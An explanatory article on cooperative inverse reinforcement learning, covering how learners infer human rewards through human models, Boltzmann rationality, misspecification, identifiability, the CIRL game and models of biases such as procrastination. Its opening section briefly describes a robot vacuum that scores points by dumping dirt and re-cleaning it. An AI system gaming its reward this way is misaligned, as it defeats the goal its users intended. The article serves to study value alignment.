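# Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning and its dependence on a model of human irrationality

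## Inferring what someone wants from what they do

Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) is a mathematical model of a machine that serves a person without knowing in advance what that person wants. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) sets it up as a two-player game. The human, H, and the robot, R, always receive the same score, but only H knows the goal, and R has to learn it from what H does. The game grew out of inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), an older family of methods for inferring a person's goals from a record of their behaviour. Both require an assumption about how people turn goals into actions, which people do imperfectly. They forget, put things off and take the wrong jar off the shelf. What a learner can find out about a person's goals depends on what its designers assume about such lapses.

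Writing a goal down, the obvious alternative to inferring it, is hard. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues recall King Midas, who asked for everything he touched to turn to gold, and a textbook robot vacuum cleaner that earns points for cleaning up dirt. The robot scores highest by dumping the dirt back on the floor and cleaning it up again, indefinitely. Even simple chores are hard to specify. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) repeats a complaint by Christiano and colleagues that the theory offers no guidance on what to reward if a robot is to scramble an egg.

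The argument for inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is that people act on their goals even when they cannot state them. Steinhardt and Evans, in an essay on its pitfalls, name the computer scientist Stuart Russell as the main proponent of using IRL to teach human values to machines, eventually including machines far more powerful than any human. Part of its appeal is that any record of human behaviour is a potential source of data. The method already works at scale on narrower problems. Rawat and Rust report that Google Maps learned what travellers care about in a route from 110 million trips, and that its recommendations improved by 16 to 24% on a measure of route quality.

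### Planning, and planning in reverse

Suppose H is in a kitchen, deciding between coffee and tea. A *state* is a description of how things stand: beans whole, beans ground, coffee in the cup, tea in the cup. An *action* is something H can do in a state, such as grinding the beans or steeping a tea bag. Transition probabilities give the chance that an action in one state leads to each possible next state. A *reward function* assigns a number to each event according to how much H values it. Suppose grinding is a nuisance worth −0.2, brewing and drinking the coffee is worth 1.2, and tea is worth 0. The symbol θ stands for whichever of these numbers the learner does not know. Together, the states, actions, transition probabilities and reward function form a Markov decision process. It usually also includes a discount factor γ, a number below 1 that shrinks rewards the later they arrive, but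 this example is short enough to leave it out. A *policy* is a rule for what H does in each state.

Planning derives a policy from the reward function. An action's *value* is its immediate reward plus the rewards that follow. Grinding beans has an immediate reward of −0.2 but leads to coffee, so its value is −0.2 + 1.2 = 1. The value of tea is 0, so a good planner grinds the beans. Someone who looked only one step ahead would never grind them, because tea has the higher immediate reward.

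IRL infers a reward function from behaviour. *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) introduced the problem to machine learning, though the control theorist Rudolf Kalman had posed a version of it in 1964 and economists had long inferred preferences from purchases. In the driving example that Steinhardt and Evans use, the states are the possible positions and orientations of a car, the actions are signals to the steering wheel and brakes, and the data are a log of an expert's driving. The log contains no rewards, so the learner has to find a reward function that would explain the driving.

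### The human model

Bayes' rule tells the learner how to do this when several reward functions are in play:

P(θ | behaviour) ∝ P(behaviour | θ) × P(θ)

P(θ) is the prior, the probability that the learner gives to each candidate reward function before watching H. P(θ | behaviour) is the posterior, the probability afterwards. P(behaviour | θ) is the probability that a person with goals θ would have acted as H did. This term is the *human model*, which statisticians call the likelihood, and it is the only place where H's behaviour enters the calculation. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". The learner multiplies the prior by the likelihood, then rescales the results so that they add up to one. Designers can change the human model without changing the rest of the calculation. In *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), each model of the expert amounts to a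 different likelihood function.

The simplest human model, in which H always chooses the best option, fails when H's choices are inconsistent. If H makes coffee on Monday and tea on Tuesday, the model rules out a preference for coffee because of Tuesday's choice and a preference for tea because of Monday's. The only remaining hypothesis is that H is completely indifferent between the two, which is too strong a conclusion to draw from one unusual choice.

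Most work therefore uses a softer rule, *Boltzmann rationality*. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe it as a form of noisy optimality: H may take any action, but takes high-value actions more often. In symbols,

P(H picks a | θ) = exp(β × value of a) / Σ exp(β × value of each option)

where the values are those that θ implies and the sum Σ runs over everything H could have picked. The number β is the *rationality parameter*. As *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) explains, β = 0 describes a person who chooses at random, and as β grows towards infinity all the probability moves to the best action.

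One cup of coffee is enough to see the formula at work. Suppose the learner starts with two hypotheses at 50% each: H values coffee one unit above tea, or H values tea one unit above coffee. H picks coffee. With β = 2, a coffee-lover picks coffee with probability e² / (e² + 1), about 0.88, and a tea-lover does so with probability 1 / (e² + 1), about 0.12. Each prior is one half, so the halves cancel:

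P(coffee-lover | coffee) = 0.88 / (0.88 + 0.12) = 88%

With β = 0, both kinds of person pick coffee half the time, so the learner learns nothing from H's choice and the posterior stays at 50%. With β = 5, the posterior for coffee is above 99%. β can also be negative. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) includes in its catalogue an "anti-rational" human of this kind, who tends to pick the worse option. At β = −2, choosing coffee becomes evidence for preferring tea, and the posterior for coffee drops to 12%. H makes the same choice in every case, and the posterior changes only because the learner's designers assume something different about H.

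*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* offers a justification for the Boltzmann formula from information theory. Suppose we know only how well H does on average. Many patterns of choice would produce that average, and the Boltzmann pattern is the one with the greatest entropy. Roughly, this means that it spreads H's choices as evenly as the average permits, without adding further assumptions. Each level of average performance corresponds to one value of β.

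Economists derived the same formula from a different assumption. In the econometric models that Rawat and Rust survey, people choose perfectly, but partly for passing reasons that an observer cannot see. If those hidden reasons follow a particular bell-like distribution, the choices look Boltzmann-random from outside. In the early Bayesian versions of IRL, the randomness is error. So if H loves coffee but makes tea on Tuesday, H may have slipped or may really have wanted tea that day. Whether a machine should swap the tea for coffee depends on which explanation is right, but both give the same probabilities for a single choice, so no statistical test on such choices can distinguish them.

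Another known weakness of the formula is that irrelevant options change its predictions. *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) connects this problem with a principle from Debreu's 1960 work. If a second, identical jar of coffee is put next to the first, then with β = 2 the predicted chance that a coffee-lover makes coffee rises from 88% to 94%, although nothing H cares about has changed. Researchers still use the model because it is simple and has helped explain how people bet and how they look at advertisements. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) notes that it is also the standard assumption in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains language models on people's choices between pairs of outputs.

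### Wrong models and ambiguous behaviour

A learner that applies Bayes' rule correctly can still infer the wrong reward function. One cause is *misspecification*, where the human model excludes the process that produced the behaviour. Suppose H prefers tea by one unit but, half asleep, takes whichever jar is at the front of the shelf, which is always the coffee. Each morning, a learner with β = 2 multiplies its odds in favour of coffee by about 7.4. After ten mornings, the odds are roughly 485 million to one. More data makes the error worse, because the learner's model does not allow for a person who prefers tea but reliably makes coffee.

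Some misspecification is unavoidable in practice, because nobody has a complete account of how preferences lead to behaviour. Skalse and Abate point out that such an account would answer many of the main questions of cognitive science and behavioural psychology. A nearly correct human model does not guarantee a nearly correct reward function. Skalse and Abate prove that the standard models tolerate some kinds of error, but that even a slightly wrong discount factor, or slightly wrong transition probabilities, can lead to very large errors in the inferred rewards.

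The other cause would remain even with a perfect human model. A reward function is *identifiable* if unlimited data would single it out, and in IRL it usually is not, because people can do the same thing for different reasons. Ng and Russell found the exact extent of this for a human who acts optimally. In the form that Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give to their theorem, a policy π is optimal for a reward function r if and only if, for every action a,

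(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹ r ≥ 0

Here r is a list with one reward per state, P_π is the table of transition probabilities when H follows the policy, P_a is the same table when H takes action a in every state, and I is the identity matrix. The product (I − γP_π)⁻¹ r gives the total discounted reward that H collects from each state onward. The left-hand side is proportional to what H would lose by taking action a once and then returning to the policy, so the condition is that H never gains by doing this.

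These inequalities are linear, so they define a region of possible reward functions rather than a single one. The region always contains r = 0, the reward function of someone who cares about nothing. Every policy is equally good under r = 0, so no amount of observation can rule it out.

Part of the remaining ambiguity is harmless. Multiplying all of H's rewards by a positive number, or adding the same constant to each, doesn't change what an optimal H chooses in any environment. Amin and Singh compare this to counting in dollars or cents. Rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four states describe the same person as rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. Scaling up the rewards does make a Boltzmann-rational H choose more consistently. But H picks the better of two options 88% of the time whether the gap between their rewards is one unit with β = 2 or two units with β = 1, so the choices reveal only the product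 of β and the gap. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) concludes that estimating β requires some reward that the researchers already know.

The kitchen contains a less innocent ambiguity. H grinds beans and then drinks coffee. The original numbers were −0.2 for grinding and 1.2 for the coffee, but a learner could equally conclude that H loves grinding (1) and is indifferent to coffee (0). The total is 1 in both cases, so the predicted behaviour is identical. Now a friend offers H a choice between ready-made coffee and tea. On the original numbers H takes the coffee, and on the alternative ones H does not mind which. The general recipe for such lookalikes is to pick any function h of the state and replace the reward for each action by

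r(s, a) + γ × (expected h of the next state) − h(s)

In the kitchen, h is 1.2 for "beans ground" and 0 otherwise. Rawat and Rust stress that all the reward functions in this family imply the same behaviour in the original environment but can imply different behaviour in a new one. Skalse and Abate similarly conclude that, for the standard human models, the ambiguity is harmless while the learner stays in the environment where it learned, but good results are not guaranteed in other environments.

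A machine that only has to copy an expert may not need to know the expert's reward function. Abbeel and Ng (2004) proved in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that their algorithm comes close to the expert's performance even though it may never recover that function. Their guarantee doesn't cover a machine that has to act for H in situations H never demonstrated.

The friend's offer also suggests a remedy, watching H in more than one environment. Amin and Singh illustrate it with an agent in a maze that always takes the shortest path to a square x. The agent may want only x, or it may also get a small reward from a square y on the way. Moving the walls settles the question, because the agent then has to choose between a long walk to x and a short one to y.

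They show that an experimenter who can freely rearrange the environment needs only a small number of experiments to recover an optimal agent's reward function to any desired accuracy, up to the dollars-or-cents ambiguity and provided the agent is not indifferent among all states. First, the experimenter has the agent choose between pairs of states, halving the list of candidates each time, until the best and worst states are known. Then, for each remaining state, the agent chooses between staying there and taking a gamble between the best and the worst. The experimenter adjusts the odds until the agent is indifferent between the two options, and those odds give the state's reward on a scale from 0 to 1. The experimenter can test many states at once, so the number of experiments grows only with the logarithm of the number of states.

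Amin and Singh concede that no real experimenter has such power, and they also tested a version in which the experimenter could only build walls in a ten-by-ten grid. The largest reward in that test was 10, and the best method that used a single maze still misestimated the reward of at least one square by more than 5.

A learner can still infer what H wants from noisy choices, so long as it knows what kind of noise they contain. In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) studied an agent whose choices follow a close relative of the Boltzmann rule. They proved that observing the agent in two sufficiently different environments, or with two different discount factors in the same environment, can determine its reward function up to a constant. Their proof assumes that the learner knows the form of the agent's randomness, and a learner that must also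 discover how H goes wrong faces a further ambiguity. Cooperation alone does not remove the ordinary ambiguity about the reward either. H can actively help the learner in the CIRL game, but *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) observes that the game still takes place in a single environment.

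## The cooperative game between human and learner

IRL produces an estimate of H's reward function but doesn't specify how a machine should use it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found two flaws in having a robot watch H, infer her reward function and then maximise it. A robot that watches H drink coffee every morning will infer that drinking coffee is rewarding, and if it adopts her reward function as its own, it will try to drink coffee. In a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan, host of the AI safety podcast AXRP, Hadfield-Menell gave the example of a robot that learns from a person's morning routine and washes its own face, when it should be making coffee while the person washes theirs. Designers can easily fix this first flaw by giving the robot the permanent goal of maximising H's reward, so that it uses what it learns about her to pursue that goal.

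The other flaw is that IRL assumes H does her task as efficiently as she can, as though nobody were learning from her. But watching H make coffee efficiently is a poor way to learn the task, because it doesn't show R where she keeps the spare supplies, or what to do about a pot that has sat too long on the hotplate. A good teacher would stop to explain these things, and a good student would ask questions and try making a cup. Standard IRL allows none of this, because H acts alone and R only watches.

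### The rules of the game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define the CIRL game as a tuple, or ordered list of ingredients:

M = ⟨S, {A_H, A_R}, T, {Θ, r}, P₀, γ⟩

One example is an office that needs paperclips and staples. The human, H, can make only two items and the robot, R, can make up to a hundred, but R doesn't know which kind H prefers.

| Element | What it is | In the office |
|---|---|---|
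| S | The possible states of the world | How many paperclips and staples H owns, and whose turn it is |
| A_H | H's possible actions | Make 2 staples, 1 of each, or 2 paperclips |
| A_R | R's possible actions | Make 90 staples, 50 of each, or 90 paperclips |
| T | The probability of each next state, given the current state and both actions | New items join the stock |
| Θ | The possible values of θ, which only H observes | Any number from 0 (only staples matter) to 1 (only paperclips matter) |
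| r | The reward function that both players share | θ × paperclips + (1 − θ) × staples |
| P₀ | The probabilities of each starting state and each θ | Every θ is equally likely |
| γ | The discount factor | 1, so later rewards count in full |

The game begins with a random draw of the starting state and θ from P₀. H sees both, but R sees only the state. At every step, the players observe the current state and choose their actions. They receive the same reward, each sees what the other did, and the world moves to its next state. R's policy can depend on all the states and actions so far, but not on θ or the rewards, which could reveal θ.

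The rules of the game do not require H to teach or R to learn. H has a reason to teach because she gets more reward when R is better informed, and R has a reason to learn because it shares her reward.

A pair of policies, one for each player, is optimal if it gives the highest expected total of discounted rewards. Finding such a pair can be very hard when both players have private information, because each may have to reason about the other's beliefs, including the other's beliefs about them. Algorithms for this general problem can take time that grows doubly exponentially with the problem's size.

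CIRL is easier because θ is the only private information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a single coordinator can plan for both players. The coordinator sees everything that H and R both see but doesn't know θ. At each step, it picks an action for R and gives H a rule that assigns an action to each possible θ. H then applies the rule to her own θ. The coordinator's problem is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a standard planning problem for one agent who cannot see the whole state. It has |S| × |Θ| hidden states, one for each combination of a world state and a θ. For any pair of policies in the original game, the coordinator has a policy that earns the same total reward.

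There is therefore an optimal pair of policies in which R's choices depend only on the current state and its belief about θ, and H's depend only on those and θ itself. R needs a model of the human to form that belief, but in the proof it already has one because the coordinator wrote H's rule.

### Paperclips and staples

The office game has two turns. H acts first while R watches, in the learning phase, and then R acts alone, in the deployment phase. By then R will see no more of H's behaviour, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that it should act as if θ were equal to m, the average of θ under R's current belief. Ninety staples are then worth 90(1 − m), 50 of each are worth 50, and 90 paperclips are worth 90m. So R makes staples when m is below 4/9, paperclips when m is above 5/9, and 50 of each in between.

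Suppose H makes two staples when θ is below 1/3, two paperclips when it is above 2/3, and one of each otherwise. When R sees her make two staples, its belief about θ becomes spread evenly between 0 and 1/3, with a mean of 1/6. The expected value of 90 staples is 90 × 5/6 = 75, compared with 50 for the mixture and 15 for paperclips, so R makes 90 staples.

IRL instead assumes that H considers only the reward from her own turn. She makes two staples if θ is below 1/2, two paperclips if it is above 1/2, and one of each if it is exactly 1/2. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call this demonstration by expert. If R expects this behavior and sees H make two staples, it infers that θ is between 0 and 1/2, with a mean of 1/4, so it makes 90 staples. If H makes two paperclips, R makes 90 paperclips, and if she makes one of each, R makes 50 of each.

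Now let H take R's response into account. Her total reward over both turns is:

- 92(1 − θ) if she makes two staples and R makes 90 more
- 1 + 50 = 51 if she makes one of each and R makes 50 of each
- 92θ if she makes two paperclips and R makes 90 more

The middle option is best when θ lies between 41/92 and 51/92, or roughly 0.45 and 0.55. At θ = 0.49, two staples are worth 1.02 to H and one of each is worth 1, so she gives up 0.02 on her own turn by teaching. In return, R makes 50 of each, worth 50 to her, instead of 90 staples, worth 45.9. R's responses are still the best when H plays this way, so the two policies are in equilibrium. The example proves that expert demonstrations are not always the best way to teach a learner, even one that expects expert demonstrations.

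In this example, teaching raises the expected total, averaged over all values of θ, from 69 to about 69.3. The gain is small because H is rarely close enough to indifference for teaching to matter.

### Demonstrations on a grid

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also tested teaching in a larger problem, where H steers a robot around a grid and the robot must then act alone from a random square. Each square's reward is a weighted sum of features, which are smooth bumps centred on points that both players know. The weights are θ, and only H knows them. Solving this game exactly would take too long, so they gave H an approximate teaching rule. She picks the route τ that maximises

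φ(τ)·θ − η‖φ_θ − φ(τ)‖²

φ(τ) adds up the features along the route, and φ_θ is the total R would expect from someone with weights θ. The left-hand term is the reward H collects along the route. The right-hand term penalises a route that would mislead R about θ, and η scales this penalty.

They compared this instructive H with an expert H on 500 randomly drawn reward functions, using either 3 or 10 features. R learned by maximum-entropy IRL, which applies the Boltzmann rule to whole routes. In their illustrated example, the expert went straight to the square with the highest reward and stayed there, so R learned little except where the peak was. The instructive H visited both rewarding areas. Across the experiment, instructive demonstrations led to lower regret (the reward lost by acting on the inferred θ instead of the true one) and more accurate estimates of the reward function. Both versions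 of H were computer programs, and the instructive one had a good approximation of how R would learn, so the experiment doesn't show whether people teach this way.

A follow-up varied how optimal R expected H to be. Maximum-entropy IRL controls this with a parameter λ, which plays the same role as β, so at λ = 0 R learns nothing. At very high λ, R expects only the best route, and many reward functions share the same best route, so H has no way to signal which of them is hers. Regret was lowest between these extremes. The best λ was the one that let R tell H's signals apart. It was not an estimate of how often H made mistakes, since the teaching rule contained no random errors.

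### What the game assumes about H

In CIRL, H knows θ from the start. Hadfield-Menell told Filan that this "seems perhaps fishy". For example, a person from a society without tea or coffee has to try both before their choices show which they prefer, so a robot would be wrong to treat the first cup as a firm preference. Hadfield-Menell and Lawrence Chan relaxed the assumption in a model called the assistive multi-armed bandit, where H learns her own rewards by trial and error while R watches.

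The game also assumes that θ never changes, which is hard to combine with a simple model of the human. Hadfield-Menell argued that if θ stands for H's deepest interests, it may well be constant, but she may not know it herself, and its connection to her behaviour could be extremely complicated. Her behaviour is easier to interpret if θ stands for her current desires, but then θ will change from day to day.

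Both players are assumed to know P₀, the probabilities with which nature draws θ. Hadfield-Menell told Filan that research on these games still lacked a rigorous way of choosing P₀. Filan pointed out that some errors in P₀ matter more than others. A Bayesian learner can recover from initially giving the true θ half the probability it should, but not from giving it zero probability.

The most demanding assumption is that R knows how H's policy depends on θ. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that nobody can program a real person to follow the coordinator's rule. Even two perfectly rational players can misunderstand each other if they haven't agreed on a convention. *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (Fisac, Gates et al., 2017) describes a panel with a blue button and a red button. H could press blue to ask for either the blue object or the red one, and either convention works as long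 as R uses it too.

More elaborate conventions can carry far more information. Hadfield-Menell gave Filan the example of H spelling out her whole reward function in binary by stepping left and right in a maze. But if R misreads the code, there is no limit to how badly it might serve her. He considered ordinary demonstrations less informative but much safer, since they rely only on people tending to do things that resemble what they want.

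People don't always do that either. In the office example, suppose that H strongly prefers paperclips, with θ = 0.9, but makes two staples because she has always made staples. A learner that expects expert play concludes that θ is below 1/2 and makes 90 staples. These are worth 90 × 0.1 = 9 to her, whereas 90 paperclips would have been worth 81. R would have served her better by not watching, because its starting belief has a mean of 1/2 and it would have made 50 of each, worth 50 to her.

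A learner that expects H to teach makes the same mistake, because it interprets two staples as meaning that θ is below 41/92. In both cases R assigns the true θ a probability of zero, which no later evidence could raise. If R allows for random slips by H, the true θ keeps a nonzero probability, but R may still act the same way. Under the Boltzmann model with β = 1, the two staples lower R's mean estimate of θ to about 0.35, which is still low enough for R to make 90 staples. R hedges by making 50 of each only when β is below about one third. A learner that knew about H's habit would treat the staples as no evidence about θ and also make 50 of each.

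### Replacing the rational human

The 2016 reduction gives R a policy that is optimal only if H is perfectly rational. Fisac and colleagues modeled H as a noisy teacher instead. Their H follows the Boltzmann formula, but the value of each action includes its effect on R's belief, and so on how well R will help her later. R uses the same formula to interpret her actions. They tested this in a simulated kitchen with four possible recipes, where the team earned a reward only for cooking the one H wanted. At β = 5, the team succeeded 97% of the time, against 46% when H acted as a lone expert and R used standard IRL. At β = 1, where H's choices were mostly noise, teaching helped little, and the figures were 29% and 24%.

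Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found a way to plan with many other models of H. Their algorithm works backwards from the last step of the game. Suppose that R has a plan, which specifies its response to anything H might do. H knows θ, so for each possible θ the algorithm can calculate what every one of her actions would be worth, given R's planned response. These numbers are her Q-values. The designers supply a human model, π_H, that turns Q-values into probabilities of action. The value of R's plan in a state s, where s now includes θ, is then

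V(s) = r(s) + γ Σ π_H(a | Q_H) × Q_H(s, a)

with the sum running over H's actions a. If π_H always picks the action with the highest Q-value, H is the rational player of the original game. If π_H is the Boltzmann formula, she is noisy.

This method also requires much less computation. The coordinator in the 2016 proof must consider every rule H might follow, and their number grows exponentially with the number of possible θs. In a kitchen with two ingredients, each player has three actions (prepare one, prepare the other, or do nothing). With six recipes, the coordinator has 3⁶ × 3 = 2,187 combinations to consider at each step. Malik and colleagues need to consider only R's 3 actions, because H's follow from her Q-values. With three recipes, the standard exact method took 395 seconds and theirs took 0.11 seconds. With four or more, the standard method ran out of memory, while theirs solved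 the six-recipe problem in about 0.3 seconds.

In some solutions, H teaches R what she wants through her behaviour. In one game, H wants either soup, which needs tomatoes, or a sandwich, which doesn't. If she wants soup, she prepares tomatoes. If she wants a sandwich, she does nothing for a turn, although she could have been preparing bread. R expects her to prepare tomatoes if she wants soup, so it infers from the pause that she wants a sandwich. R would infer the same thing if H had paused only because the phone rang.

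Their relaxation of rationality is therefore limited. H no longer has to choose well, but R must still know the probability of each choice she might make. Her choices must also depend on Q-values that take R's future behaviour into account, so she can make mistakes in her own actions but must still predict R's correctly. The algorithm could handle the staple habit only if someone had written that habit into π_H beforehand.

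Malik and colleagues also examined what happens when the human model is wrong. They trained R on four models of H, paired it with four simulated versions of H, and recorded how often each team cooked the right recipe out of four:

| How H actually behaved | R expected a rational teacher | R expected a noisy teacher | R expected a rational lone expert | R expected a noisy lone expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
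| Rational teacher | 100% | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| Noisy teacher | 96% | 97% | 97% | 75% |
| Rational lone expert | 74% | 69% | 70% | 67% |
| Noisy lone expert | 36% | 41% | 38% | 48% |

H's behaviour mattered more than R's model of it. When H taught, three of the four learners succeeded almost every time, including one whose model of H didn't include teaching. When she was noisy and didn't teach, even the learner with the correct model succeeded only 48% of the time, and the worst learner succeeded 36% of the time. A follow-up with more kinds of H, some with a systematic preference for waiting, showed a similar pattern. However, all of these simulated people still chose largely by value, unlike the H who makes staples no matter what she wants.

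Malik and colleagues then ran a pilot study to find out whether real people teach. Twelve participants cooked with two virtual robots, one trained with CIRL and one with IRL. Over all the tasks combined, the CIRL robot's advantage was not statistically significant (p = 0.08), though it did significantly better in the hardest version, with five recipes. Ten of the twelve preferred working with the CIRL robot. Many said they had behaved similarly with both robots, and one described choosing ingredients to rule out the wrong recipes as fast as possible. These results are encouraging for CIRL, but each task lasted only two steps, ten participants had technical backgrounds, and the researchers had told everyone which robot was designed to be taught.

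### What the 2026 algorithms assume

A newer approach has R learn from the rewards themselves. Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, study a repeated version of the game (CIRL belongs to the wider family of assistance games). They credit Malik and colleagues' method and AssistanceZero, a 2025 algorithm, with good results in experiments, but seek a mathematical guarantee. In each round, H sees a new θ and acts. R sees her action but not θ, and responds. Both then receive a reward, and R observes its size.

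With that last step, the assistant no longer needs a model of why H acted as she did. It can run a separate trial-and-error learner for each of her actions and track which responses earn high rewards. It could recover from the staple habit, because if θ stayed at 0.9, it would eventually discover that its staples earned 9 and its paperclips 81. In the original game, R never sees these rewards. A real assistant would need a source for them, perhaps H's ratings, which are also human behaviour that somebody has to interpret.

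The guarantee applies to the whole team and depends on H following a demanding procedure. In each round, she feeds all the earlier values of θ into a planning algorithm, which returns one policy for her and one for the assistant, and she follows hers. The algorithm rarely changes its recommendations, which gives the assistant time to catch up. Over many rounds, the team's average reward approaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned. The total shortfall from that 63% benchmark is on the order of T^(3/4) after T rounds, and H and the assistant can reduce it to roughly √T if they agree on a code in advance.

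Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a share larger than 63% unless two classes of computational problem, RP and NP, are the same, which most computer scientists doubt. Part of the difficulty is the number of possible pairs of policies, which is already about 1.6 million with three actions per player and only ten values of θ. The guarantee allows H's preferences to change from round to round, but the whole sequence must be fixed before play begins, so it doesn't cover an H whose preferences shift in response to the assistant's actions.

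Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, keep the human model and show how much R can gain from a strong one. In their example, H and R are building one of two shapes out of blocks and have already stacked two. The wide shape needs two more blocks at the side, and the tall shape needs one at the side and one on top, in either order. H places a block, and then R places the last one.

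Suppose that H wants the wide shape, R initially gives it a probability b, and H puts a block at the side. A standard IRL learner reasons that someone who wanted the wide shape would certainly have done this, and that someone who wanted the tall one would have done it half the time. Its posterior for the wide shape is

b / (b + ½(1 − b)) = 2b / (1 + b)

If b is 0.2, the posterior is only 1/3, so R puts its block on top and completes the tall shape. If H had started with a block on top, R would have added one at the side and completed the same shape. Whenever b is below 1/3, H has no way to get the wide shape. Assuming that she is more rational doesn't help, because the calculation already assumes she is perfectly rational.

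A learner that expects teaching avoids this problem. Since the order doesn't matter, an H who wants the tall shape can put her block on top without losing any reward, which leaves the side free to signal the wide shape. If R assumes that she does this, a block at the side raises its posterior for the wide shape to 1, whatever b was. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that one round of such reasoning produces an optimal pair of policies in games they call action-separable, where every goal has its own signals and H loses no reward by signalling. The time to compute the solution grows only in proportion to the number of goals times the numbers of actions available to H and R. The office game isn't action-separable, because H has only three actions to signal infinitely many values of θ.

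They call the resulting robot corrigible because H can always steer it to her goal. The off-switch game addresses a separate question, whether the robot would let her switch it off. H can steer it only if she knows the code. The proof assumes that both players know R's starting belief and that H is a perfectly rational teacher. An ordinary H who wants the tall shape has no particular reason to start with the top and might start at the side half the time. R would then be certain that she wanted the wide shape and would build it. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac acknowledge that earlier work raised this kind of worry. They reply that a robot that reads more into H's actions is also more responsive to them, even when the model is inaccurate, and that this gives her more control over the outcome. In the block example, she has that control once she learns what a block at the side means to R.

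## How a model of mistakes recovers values from irrational behaviour

A learner that expects random mistakes can still infer a person's preferences, though the mistakes slow it down. Suppose H prefers coffee to tea by one unit but chooses according to the Boltzmann rule with β = 2, so she makes tea by mistake about one morning in eight. In a typical ten mornings, she might make coffee nine times and tea once. The tea cancels the evidence from one coffee, and the other eight coffees leave odds of about 9 million to one that she prefers coffee.

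Systematic errors go in the same direction, so they don't cancel out. *Modeling Agents with Probabilistic Programs*, an online textbook by Owain Evans, Andreas Stuhlmüller, John Salvatier and Daniel Filan, describes Fred, who smokes every day although he has tried to quit several times and still wants to. He knows about the health risks and the cravings, so false beliefs don't explain his smoking. Random error doesn't explain it either. Anyone whose choices were random enough to make them smoke every day by accident would also behave erratically in the rest of their life, and Fred is quite predictable.

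A learner can correct a systematic error only if it has information about the error's direction. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming* (2019) gives the example of a graduate student who loses sleep over a deadline and then misses it. The student clearly misjudged how long the paper would take, but a learner that assumes noisy rationality can't determine whether the student underestimated the time and wanted to finish earlier, or overestimated it and wanted to finish even later. People tend to underestimate, which psychologists call the planning fallacy, and a learner whose model of people includes this bias can make the right correction.

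Designers may know what kind of mistake to expect without knowing how prone to it a particular person is. The learner can then treat the strength of the bias, k, as one more unknown and infer it together with the reward:

P(θ, k, β | behaviour) ∝ P(behaviour | θ, k, β) × P(θ) × P(k) × P(β)

To find out what H wants, the learner adds up, for each θ, the probabilities of the combinations that contain it. The candidates for k include 0, which means no bias, so the learner can also discover that H is rational.

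### Alice and the deadline

Researchers have modelled hyperbolic discounting this way, a bias that economists and psychologists use to explain temptation and procrastination. A reward that is d days away counts for 1/(1 + kd) of its value. With k = 1, $110 tomorrow is worth $110/2 = $55, so a person prefers $100 today. If both payments are moved 30 days into the future, the $100 is worth $100/31 = $3.23 and the $110 is worth $110/32 = $3.44, so the same person prefers to wait for the larger sum, but changes her mind when the 30th day comes. The constant discount factor γ can't produce this reversal, because it reduces a reward's value by the same proportion for each extra day of waiting.

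Steinhardt and Evans use hyperbolic discounting to explain the behaviour of Alice, who has nine days to do a tedious task such as writing a paper. Each day she can work or wait. Working costs her 1 unit of effort immediately, and a day later she receives θ, the value she places on finishing, minus a small penalty for each day she waited. Suppose that θ = 4, the penalty is 0.1 a day and k = 2. On the first day, her options look like this:

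- Work today: −1 + 4/3 = 0.33
- Work tomorrow: −1/3 + 3.9/5 = 0.45

Postponing the work makes the effort seem much smaller and the reward only somewhat smaller, so she waits. On the second day, the comparison comes out the same way. Economists call her a naive discounter because each day she expects to stick to her plan of working tomorrow. The ninth day is her last chance to work, and working is then worth −1 + 3.2/3 = 0.07, slightly better than nothing, so she writes the paper. If she didn't discount, working today would be worth 3 and working tomorrow 2.9, and she would have started on the first day.

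Steinhardt and Evans compare two learners that observe Alice as she delays work on a paper. The first assumes she acts optimally apart from random noise of unknown strength. After she has waited six days, it is very confident that θ is less than 1, meaning that the paper isn't worth the effort to her. The second also allows for hyperbolic discounting at an unknown rate k, and never becomes confident of this.

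The first learner is confident that Alice doesn't care about the paper because it assumes she is noisily optimal. If such an Alice cared, working today would always be better than waiting. Under the Boltzmann rule, she picks the worse of two options less than half the time for any positive β, so the probability that she waits six days in a row is below 1 in 64. If she didn't care, she would almost certainly wait every day.

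The textbook includes a similar comparison. With two days left, the first learner estimates a 0.5% chance that Alice will do the work at the last minute, and the second estimates about 20%. The second estimate is no higher because that learner still assigns some probability to Alice being rational and indifferent to the paper, or discounting so steeply that she won't work even on the last day.

Under the first learner's model, Alice had seemed not to care about the paper. When she works on the last day and finishes it, the model can fit her behaviour only by treating all her choices as close to random. Random choices carry no information about θ, so the learner's estimate of θ returns to roughly where it began. The second learner raises its estimate of θ and hardly changes its estimate of the noise.

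Even the second learner can't determine θ exactly. If Alice makes no random slips and k = 2, she behaves this way only when θ is between 3.8 and 4.85. With a lower θ she would never write the paper, and with a higher one she would start on the first day. If k = 4, the range is 5.8 to about 8.9, so a bigger reward combined with a stronger bias can produce the same nine days.

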